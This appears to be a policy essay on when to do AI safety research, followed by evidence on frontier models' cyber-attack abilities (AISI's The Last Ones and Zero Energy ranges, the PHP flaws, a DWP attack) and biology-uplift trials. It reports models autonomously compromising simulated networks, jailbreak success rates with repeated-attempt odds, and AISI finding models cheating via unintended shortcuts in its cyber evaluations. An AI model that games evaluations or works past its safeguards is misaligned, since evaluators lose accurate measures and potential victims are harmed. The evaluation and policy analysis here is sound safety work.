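An if-then commitment postpones restrictions but not research, because researchers must develop the test for the "if" and the safeguards for the "then" beforehand. In 2025, Anthropic's policy had levels for increasingly dangerous models but did not yet define the fourth level or any above it. OpenAI's framework that year went further by requiring the company to halt development at the highest level until its safeguards met the required standard, so late research would also delay the company's own development.

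### Which work should come first?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked what people who want to prevent global catastrophes should do early and what they should leave for later. His main reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how to deal with it. He calls this nearsightedness.

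A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may then learn that another risk mattered more, that the trouble was in a different part of AI, or that other people would have solved her problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

He also gave four reasons for doing some kinds of work early:

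- Changing direction helps more the sooner it happens. If a field is working on the wrong problem, every year of delay wastes another year of everyone's effort.
- People and organisations that improve their skills early can use them for longer, as a student does who takes a degree at 20 instead of 50.
- Early work can bring in more workers. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later.
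- Some research has to happen in stages. Builders cannot start a skyscraper's tenth floor before the ninth, and extra builders do not change that.

The last of these, which Ord calls serial depth, matters most for safeguards, and he was least sure about it. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

His conclusion depended on how far away he thought the danger was. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, in which the median estimate for when there would be an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among the most prominent researchers, it was 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he advised spending the first decade mostly on changing direction, improving and recruiting, and leaving most of the specific research for later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the risk was credible or persuade other academics to take it seriously.

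Officials in 2026 are talking about models that may be only a year away. On that timescale, Ord's reasoning leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Researchers can predict fairly well what the next model will be like, because it will probably share most of its design with the current one, and new recruits would have little time to learn the job. So specific research on the next model or two should come now. Ord's warning still applies to detailed plans for systems many generations away.

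Ord later added a reason to start early, which he credits to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nobody knows when a danger will arrive, and the number of people working on it will probably grow. One more researcher could therefore make much more difference if the danger comes early, when few others have worked on it, than if it comes late. This justifies doing somewhat more early research than the most likely date alone would.

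### The case for waiting

Research on today's models may be of no use for later ones. Someone who built a monitoring system in 2022 for models that answered immediately would not have planned for models that first write out pages of reasoning. If LeCun is right that human-level AI needs a different design, much of the safety work on language models may not apply to it. This objection is weaker for research on the next generation of models, which will almost certainly be language models again.

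Safety researchers will have better tools later, including better AI, but they may gain nothing by waiting for them. If AI doubled the speed of safety research, as it has roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, a project that takes 18 months today would take nine. The same tools, though, help companies finish the dangerous model sooner.

Money spent on a safeguard against a danger that may never come can't be spent on, say, better computer security in a hospital, which would be useful whatever the next model can do. Early research can also mislead officials. A model may pass a badly designed test for the wrong reasons, and officials may then be less cautious than they would have been with no test.

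Andrew Ng made the best-known argument for waiting. When he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, he said in an interview that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and suffer badly from overcrowding and pollution there, he said, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". Robohub reposted the interview in February 2015 as *The case against killer robots*, and Splinter has the full text under the same title. Ng repeated the comparison in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, adding that nobody had even landed on Mars yet, and again at a conference in 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

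Ng claimed that the danger was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and that he did not know how to do useful work on something so distant. The second claim is an extreme form of what Ord calls nearsightedness. It depends on the first, so it gets weaker as the danger gets closer.

Ng's evidence for the distance is now out of date. He pointed out that translation programs had read more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people, so he thought AI needed significantly different methods. Researchers then found a better design, the transformer, which greatly improved translation and is the basis of nearly all of today's leading models. Ng was right that AI needed new ideas, but they arrived within a few years.

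The comparison also overlooks how quickly AI can improve. The population of Mars would grow by births and arrivals, which anyone could count, and the colonists would have decades to respond. AI models' success rate on a long task can rise from almost zero to more than a quarter in two generations. Ng was also talking about evil superintelligence, but criminals who use AI to break into computers are already a problem.

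### How much evidence should a government wait for?

People who want to wait often ask for "evidence-based" policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill about severe risks from the largest models, he said that any approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, wrote that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting highly committal policy.

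Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because the companies decide what to publish. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and even threatened them. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what had caused them, so other researchers could not learn from the episode. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may use the document in court.

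A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. The lack of an AI catastrophe so far, which sceptics cite, can mislead people in the same way.

Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence with the tobacco and oil industries' campaigns to delay regulation. I find this comparison less convincing, because doctors had already studied many smokers by the 1960s and nobody can study a model that does not exist. Their example of the ozone layer is closer, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. Officials want much the same from research on the next models.

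Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules impose little burden and produce the missing evidence.

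They list 15 such measures, including government institutes, registration of the largest models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports. In February 2025 Britain had only one, its institute. The European Union had fully or partly adopted 14. No country they examined had adopted the remaining one, which would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

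They probably understate the burden of such rules. Registering a model takes only paperwork, but independently assessing a frontier model takes scarce experts and may delay its release. They respond better to the fear that the rules will lead to stricter ones. They argue that if this happened, it would be because the new information had persuaded people, and that it is odd to protect a democracy from information.

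They also found the four milestones that Bommasani's group set in 2024, such as a list of risks and a list of possible policies, too vague to act on, and they criticised the article for leaving out five authors' ties to industry. In July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group published more specific proposals, this time with a declaration of such ties. They wanted governments to:

- encourage companies to test models before release, with outside help, and to publish the conditions of the tests;
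- require large developers to tell the public more about their safety practices;
- collect reports of harm once people are using a model;
- protect independent researchers who try to get round a model's safeguards in good faith, since companies' terms of use often forbid this.

They also proposed strengthening defences that would help even without AI, such as checks by firms that sell biological materials. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify doing nothing.

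The two groups therefore want many of the same things now. They mainly differ over how much evidence a government needs before it limits what companies may build or release. Since Newsom's veto, California has moved toward the measures both groups support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discussed the evidence dilemma and recommended policies that generate evidence. Later that year the state passed SB 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents.

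Most of these measures produce evidence about models that already exist or nearly do. They would give earlier and better warnings, but a warning is early enough only if there is still time to develop the safeguard.

### An illustrative calculation

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a safeguard takes 18 months to develop, the danger is at least 18 months away, and the first clear warning will come four months before the danger. A government that starts now will have the safeguard in time, while one that waits for the warning will get it 14 months after the danger arrives.

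Starting early pays if

P × r × 14 × h > cost

P is the chance that the danger arrives at all, r is the chance that the early research works on the model that poses the danger (that it "transfers"), and h is the harm per month without the safeguard. The table shows the expected benefit for four combinations of P and r, assuming that h is £1 billion and the cost is £120 million.

| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
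|---|---|---|
| P = 0.01 | £14 million | £42 million |
| P = 0.1 | £140 million | £420 million |

Someone with the worried view (P = 0.1, r = 0.3) expects £420 million of benefit for £120 million, and should start the research. Someone with the sceptical view (P = 0.01, r = 0.1) expects only £14 million of benefit for the same cost, and should not. They agree about the harm, the cost, the warning and the 18 months, so the 30-fold difference in expected benefit comes entirely from P and r.

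The research breaks even when the probability of the danger multiplied by the chance that the research transfers to the new model (P × r) is about 0.0086. If the chance of transfer is 30%, the danger needs to be only about 3% likely. If the sceptic accepted the other side's estimate of transfer but kept his own estimate of the danger, the benefit would be £42 million, too little to cover the cost. If he instead accepted only their estimate of the danger, the benefit would be £140 million, just enough to cover it.

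In 2015, Ng would have put both P and r close to zero. Kaplan mostly disputes P, at least for human extinction. Someone who expects a new design to replace language models should set r low for the systems that follow, but not for the next generation.

A person who cannot decide between the two views should probably start the research, because the average benefit exceeds £120 million once the worried view has a little more than a one-in-four chance of being right. Anyone who can invent the harm, though, can use this reasoning to justify almost any research. If h is raised to £100 billion a month, the average benefit is £1.4 billion even on the sceptic's figures. An official who uses this kind of calculation should therefore have to defend h as well.

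Warning time also deserves more attention. With P at 0.1, each extra month of warning is worth £100 million to a government that waits, if the tests are right and the government acts on them. If testers could give 18 months' notice, waiting would leave no gap. For someone who doubts that early safeguards will transfer, improving the tests may be the better investment.

Several things are missing from the sum:

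- The danger may come sooner. If it is ten months away, starting now shortens the unprotected period by six months, not 14.
- It may also come much later. If it is five years away, the government could wait three years, learn more and still be in time, but it would have to know that.
- Later research may be faster. If AI tools cut the work to nine months, waiting leaves a gap of only five months, and the worried person's benefit falls to £150 million.
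- Harm does not arrive in equal monthly amounts. People adapt to some attacks, while a single epidemic could do most of its damage before anyone finishes a safeguard.
- The £120 million might do more good elsewhere, so it is not enough for the benefit to exceed the cost.
- Finding out that the danger is small has value too.

The calculation also leaves out the option of funding the research in stages. A government could spend the first £12 million testing a simple version of the safeguard on two successive generations of models. If it works on the first generation but fails completely on the second, r is probably low, and the government can stop with nine-tenths of the money unspent.

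## How much do new models add to the danger of cyber attacks?

Officials have better evidence about cyber attacks than about any other danger from AI. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep building harder tests. The damage AI has done in real attacks is much harder to estimate. The British authorities think attackers have mostly used AI to exploit old weaknesses faster and more cheaply.

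### From beginners' exercises to whole attacks

AISI's early tests were separate puzzles in which a model had to find and exploit a flaw. In May 2024, AISI reported that leading models could solve the simple puzzles but not the harder ones. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to just over 10% in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. In 2025, one model completed tasks that usually require a person with more than ten years' experience.

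An attack on a company is a long series of such tasks, and a model that can do each one may still fail to complete the series. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In a range called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to get from first access to complete control of a small, weakly defended company's network. A human expert would need roughly 14 hours for all 32, according to Verik Editorial's *The Architecture That Was Named*. The testers give the model access to the network, then record how far it gets on its own. The range therefore does not test whether the model could break in from outside.

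AISI first tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and none finished the test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which cites press coverage. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish, also in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

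The newer version may not have been much better than the first. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5's result is more informative because it suggests that the gains extend beyond one family of models, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were nearly level on AISI's hardest separate tasks, at 71.4% and 68.6%. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos could not keep this level of skill within one company for long.

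### How fast are the tasks getting longer?

AISI applies METR's 50% time horizon to its own cyber tasks. For the best models, the horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. AISI estimated in its 2025 report that the horizon doubled every eight months or less, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Going from one hour to an eight-hour working day requires three doublings, or at most two years at the first rate and about 14 months at the second.

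In May AISI reported that the latest models had also exceeded its earlier trends. Progress may have sped up again, or two companies may have released unusually strong models within weeks of each other. The tasks cover a narrow set of skills, and the times humans need to complete them are experts' estimates.

Test results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, the highest limit AISI tried, so a low limit would have hidden part of its ability. Cheating can inflate scores, because a model that reaches the answer by an unintended shortcut looks more skilled than it is unless someone reads the record of what it did. In July, AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

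### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was always breakable, because its designers had built a way through it. AISI planned no such route in its next major range, Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building the range, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

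In AISI's hardened cyber range, the models had to gain administrator control of the research part of the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage it. Two OpenAI models did so the first time AISI used the range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives their typical times and costs.

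| Model | Released | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The "five hours" in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, and its typical run took three times as long. Even so, Astra needed less than half the time and money of a model about two months older. Both models also treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

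The change from no successes to no failures probably exaggerates the gap between Sol and Astra, because a range counts only complete attacks. The security company Irregular tested both models on several sets of challenges and found a big but less abrupt improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges that use real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy ones, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite". Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the hard ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

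Zero Energy had its own fault, a configuration error that let the models reach internal systems AISI had meant to block, though they still had no passwords. AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but it only weakly supports the claim that they could break in from the internet. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

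The network was also simpler than a real company's. It had no cloud services or real users, its software lacked the latest security updates, and a standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. But the models had no human help, and AISI thinks that better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve their results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' skill, but an attack on a real company could be less likely to succeed than the test results suggest.

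### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities, and the two highest levels for cyber security are "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level could help with complex intrusions or with developing attacks on unknown flaws. In late 2025 the company warned that some coming models might reach that level, after its models' score on one set of challenges rose from 27% to 76% in three months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. A model at the Critical level can devise and carry out new attacks on protected targets by itself. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating in September 2026.

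*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (News, 2026) reports that AISI's researchers found the Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models. This counts against the suspicion that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to advertise its product, because the models passed a test that an outside body had built and expected them to fail.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the public cannot simply ask Astra to repeat what it did in them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests designed to get round the safeguards, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, 20 requests would still have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk, which should make repeated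 attempts riskier for the user. A single successful request would also provide much less help than the long run of unrestricted work the models did in Zero Energy.

### Does it matter that nobody defended the network?

In The Last Ones, the network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy partly addresses this uncertainty because it had much stronger security and automatic protection on its computers. But no person or AI system watched the alerts and responded.

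Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said they gave no evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations by themselves. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

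Haigh expected such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time. An attack that began at six on a Friday evening and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would end before half past nine on Saturday morning. A bank with a security team on duty all weekend might well stop it, but a small manufacturer whose IT manager is away until Monday would not. Testing the models on a range defended by a human team would show how often they get caught and how much trying to avoid detection slows them down.

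### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The same skills also help people who repair software. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a contest in which seven teams' AI systems searched for 70 flaws the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 and repaired 43 (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, August 2025).

The British government has begun to use frontier models to defend its own systems. AISI's engineers had models search their research platform for faulty settings, as described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026). DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes work to apply frontier models to cyber defence across government, on the grounds that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real systems.

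A larger project, the Cyber Shield, is still mostly a plan. According to Lagonsin's *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (2026), some of its AI agents would look for weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and others would defend those systems. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* reports that the government has announced £60 million for the first phase and £70 million for a centre that will deal with vulnerabilities.

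Defenders have an advantage because they can examine their own systems first. But once they find a flaw, somebody still has to write a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By one common estimate, 70% of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. The PHP Foundation had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. At the foundation's request, researchers from the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. By 11 August, one of them had found that attackers could exploit the weakness. OpenAI's researchers reached the same result that day, and another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported two critical flaws.

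The repair took more than two months because it required large changes to PHP. PHP's developers released the repair on 21 October, a day early, after details had leaked. Within 45 minutes, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks, soon rising to millions, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reports by WIRED and the Guardian. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed the update.

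It is well established that AI helped discover the flaws, though the researchers were experts and did not leave the work to the models. Whether AI played a part in the attacks is not well established. Amazon detected attempts to exploit the flaws even before the announcement and did not know how those attackers had learned of them, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*. Amazon described the flaw as "now being broadly exploited in the wild", while the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful exploitation. Amazon may have been counting attempts, and the PHP Foundation only break-ins.

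Tom's Hardware notes that perhaps nobody could ever have exploited the flaws without AI, so the researchers' discovery may itself have been a source of the danger. But three teams used AI to find the flaws in the same summer. A criminal group with similar tools and skills could probably have found them too, and would not have warned anyone.

Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber security coordinator, gave AFP a more general reason for calm in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). Attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of known flaws, and he saw no sign that the rate was rising. But if AI doubles the number of known flaws and the rate stays the same, attackers will exploit twice as many. Attackers have also become faster. A working demonstration of an attack used to take a month or two to appear, and criminals took about as long again to add it to their toolkits.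 Daniel said both now happen within hours or days.

Large companies no longer have time to test a security fix thoroughly before installing it. Daniel expects a chaotic few years, followed by safer software as developers use AI to find flaws before release. If he is right, defenders may eventually gain more than attackers, but new models could do a lot of harm first.

### Would an older or cheaper model do?

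If a smaller model can find the same flaws, the newest one adds little danger, and restricting it does little good. The PHP case partly supports this view. Under expert direction, GPT-5.6 Sol helped researchers at Calif and OpenAI find a critical flaw in some of the world's most widely used software. But Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and could not carry out a whole attack on a well-secured network by itself. The newest models therefore seem to add the most danger when no expert is there to help them.

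Attackers also do a lot with cheap models. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has found attackers using openly available models or buying illegal access to commercial ones from resellers. OpenAI's refusals and account checks do not protect against attackers who use models whose weights are public.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that two strong open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurement whether open models would repeat the recent jumps, but Haigh also expects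 open-weight models to reach this level of skill during 2027.

Restrictions on the newest models can therefore give defenders some months, which help only if they use them. OpenAI calls this period the "Defender's Window". In the PHP case, the developers needed more than two of those months to write the repair, before any website owner could install it.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

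There is much less evidence about actual damage than about how models perform in tests. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions detected an attack on the night of 26 November 2026 and took several services offline. Pensioners and benefit claimants could not use some online services, but payments continued. The department described the incident as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" and had found no evidence that anyone had compromised personal details, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (The Korea Times, 2026).

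Somebody attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which shut down services in response. Officials suspect that the attackers used AI, but the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding, and it has not named the attackers or the AI tools that Burnham thought they had used, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* points out. Engadget nevertheless called the attack "an AI-powered hack". Nobody has shown publicly that the attack needed AI, let alone a new model. If the investigators publish records of what the attackers' software did, outsiders will be able to judge whether a person with ordinary tools could have done the same.

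### More reports of AI-assisted attacks

The NCSC counted more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months together. This is better evidence of a change, because the count covers many organisations, but it doesn't show how large the problem is. If there had been two reports a month from May to October, 13 in November would have exceeded the six-month total. The centre received 1,831 reports of all kinds of cyber attack in the year to August, about 150 a month, and judged 80 of the incidents nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The NCSC also published guidance on AI-assisted attacks in November, which may have led more victims to recognise and report them.

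The centre dates the rise to September. It has described attackers using software made for legitimate security tests, in which an AI model plans the steps and adapts to the results. Some attacks put services out of action or gave the attackers access to systems. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary criminals lacked.

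The NCSC's annual report rates it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, attributed this to weaknesses "tolerated for far too long" that could now be found and exploited on a huge scale, rather than to AI inventing new ways to attack.

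The danger the next model adds therefore depends on the victim. A clinic with an unpatched five-year-old server is already at risk from criminals with a cheap open model, and a better model adds little to that risk. A company with mostly good security has been fairly safe because few people had the skill and patience to get through its defences. A model that can work through a well-secured network for $168 could put that company at much greater risk, unless its security team notices the attack in time.

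## How much do new models help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

Governments have cited biological and chemical weapons from the start in their case for urgent safety research. A single release could kill thousands of people, and a disease can keep spreading long after the attack. But evidence of how much models help is much harder to collect than it is for cyber attacks, because AISI can test a model's attacks on a simulated network, but nobody can safely or legally ask a beginner to make a real weapon.

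Besides knowing how to make a biological or chemical weapon, an attacker needs the will to kill people, materials and equipment obtained without attracting attention, the skill to make a usable product, and a way to spread it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, thinks much of the difficulty lies in moving from theory to practice. Much of a virologist's skill is in working out why a delicate experiment failed, which can't be learned from textbooks alone.

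Help with one step raises the overall danger by less than it raises success at that step. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a future laboratory study found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double.

Making parts of a biological weapon to test whether AI helps would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as written plans, exam questions, computer tasks and laboratory work with harmless organisms.

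### Written plans and exam questions

RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI published two early studies in January 2024. RAND compared attack plans people drafted with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in viability. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that those with GPT-4 and the internet were at most slightly more accurate than those with the internet alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

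A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Still, the two results were fairly reassuring about the models of the time. They are weak evidence about today's models, which can provide far more information about biology.

The best-known measure of that knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025. It has 322 questions about solving laboratory problems. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts (METR, 2026), and by 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

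Beginners who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, better than the unaided experts but, by this comparison, about half of what the models could achieve alone. A likely reason is that people who need a model's help cannot easily tell when it is wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of cold-war weapons programmes, regards this as a basic problem with uplift.

AISI found that models had a similar lead over experts in its own tests. On its open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. The best models of 2025 scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. The models' lead over chemists was smaller.

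AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for producing a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. Odds differ from probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

### Biology on a computer

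In a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks than beginners with only the internet. A sceptical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, highlights the underlying accuracy rates, which were 5% without AI and 17% with it, so beginners with AI still got more than four in five tasks wrong. Those rates differ by a factor of about 3.4, so the published figure probably compares odds.

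Models do much better when they work without a beginner. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine biology with programming, and every agent did better than the median expert. In a follow-up check, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then correctly assembled some DNA. Such robots could eventually replace part of the manual skill that beginners lack, but someone would still have to buy the robot, supply it and notice when a run went wrong.

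Deciding what to do next is harder for the models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 real decisions from the records of biology laboratories. Each agent saw what the scientists had known at the time and had to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test comes from a start-up, and its marking follows what the laboratory decided, so it may penalise some sensible alternatives. But it suggests that even the models of autumn 2026 would often be poor guides for a beginner whose experiment has failed.

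### The laboratory trial of 2025

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant methods. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

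Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

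Three of the five tasks formed a "core" sequence that imitates the main steps of making a virus from scratch. The virus was harmless and could not multiply on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
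| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. None of the differences in success rates was statistically significant among everyone who started, but the advantage in growing cells was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

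The participants' opinions fit these modest results. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

People who used the models more did not grow cells any more successfully. But in AISI's unpublished studies, beginners who consulted a model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Without AISI's figures, it is hard to tell why the results differ. Keen participants may ask more questions and work more carefully, which would make the model look more useful than it was.

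### What the trial can and cannot rule out

So few participants succeeded that a couple of lucky ones could have reversed the main result. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (5.2% versus 6.6%), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the AI group's could therefore have been from about 1.6% to about 17%.

The researchers planned the trial expecting many more people to succeed than did, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

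After seeing how few people had finished, Hong's team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74, which would cut the chance of success by about a quarter, and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The model also gave a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

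The trial does not show whether the AI models helped. Its data are consistent with no effect and with a doubling of success at a typical task, but not with a fivefold or tenfold uplift for the average beginner. Forecasters surveyed before the trial predicted that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would finish the core sequence, but only four did.

The interval also applies only to conditions like those in the trial. The participants were given a laboratory and materials, they did not have to combine the tasks into one project, and the virus was easier to make than influenza. An attacker working alone would face more obstacles. But he might practise with the models for much longer than the participants, who had four hours of training, and he could use newer models.

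### Two readings of the same result

People who doubt the danger point to the trial's main result, that AI gave no significant advantage even with the filters off. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, thinks this result should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Another member of the team, writing for METR, reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk.

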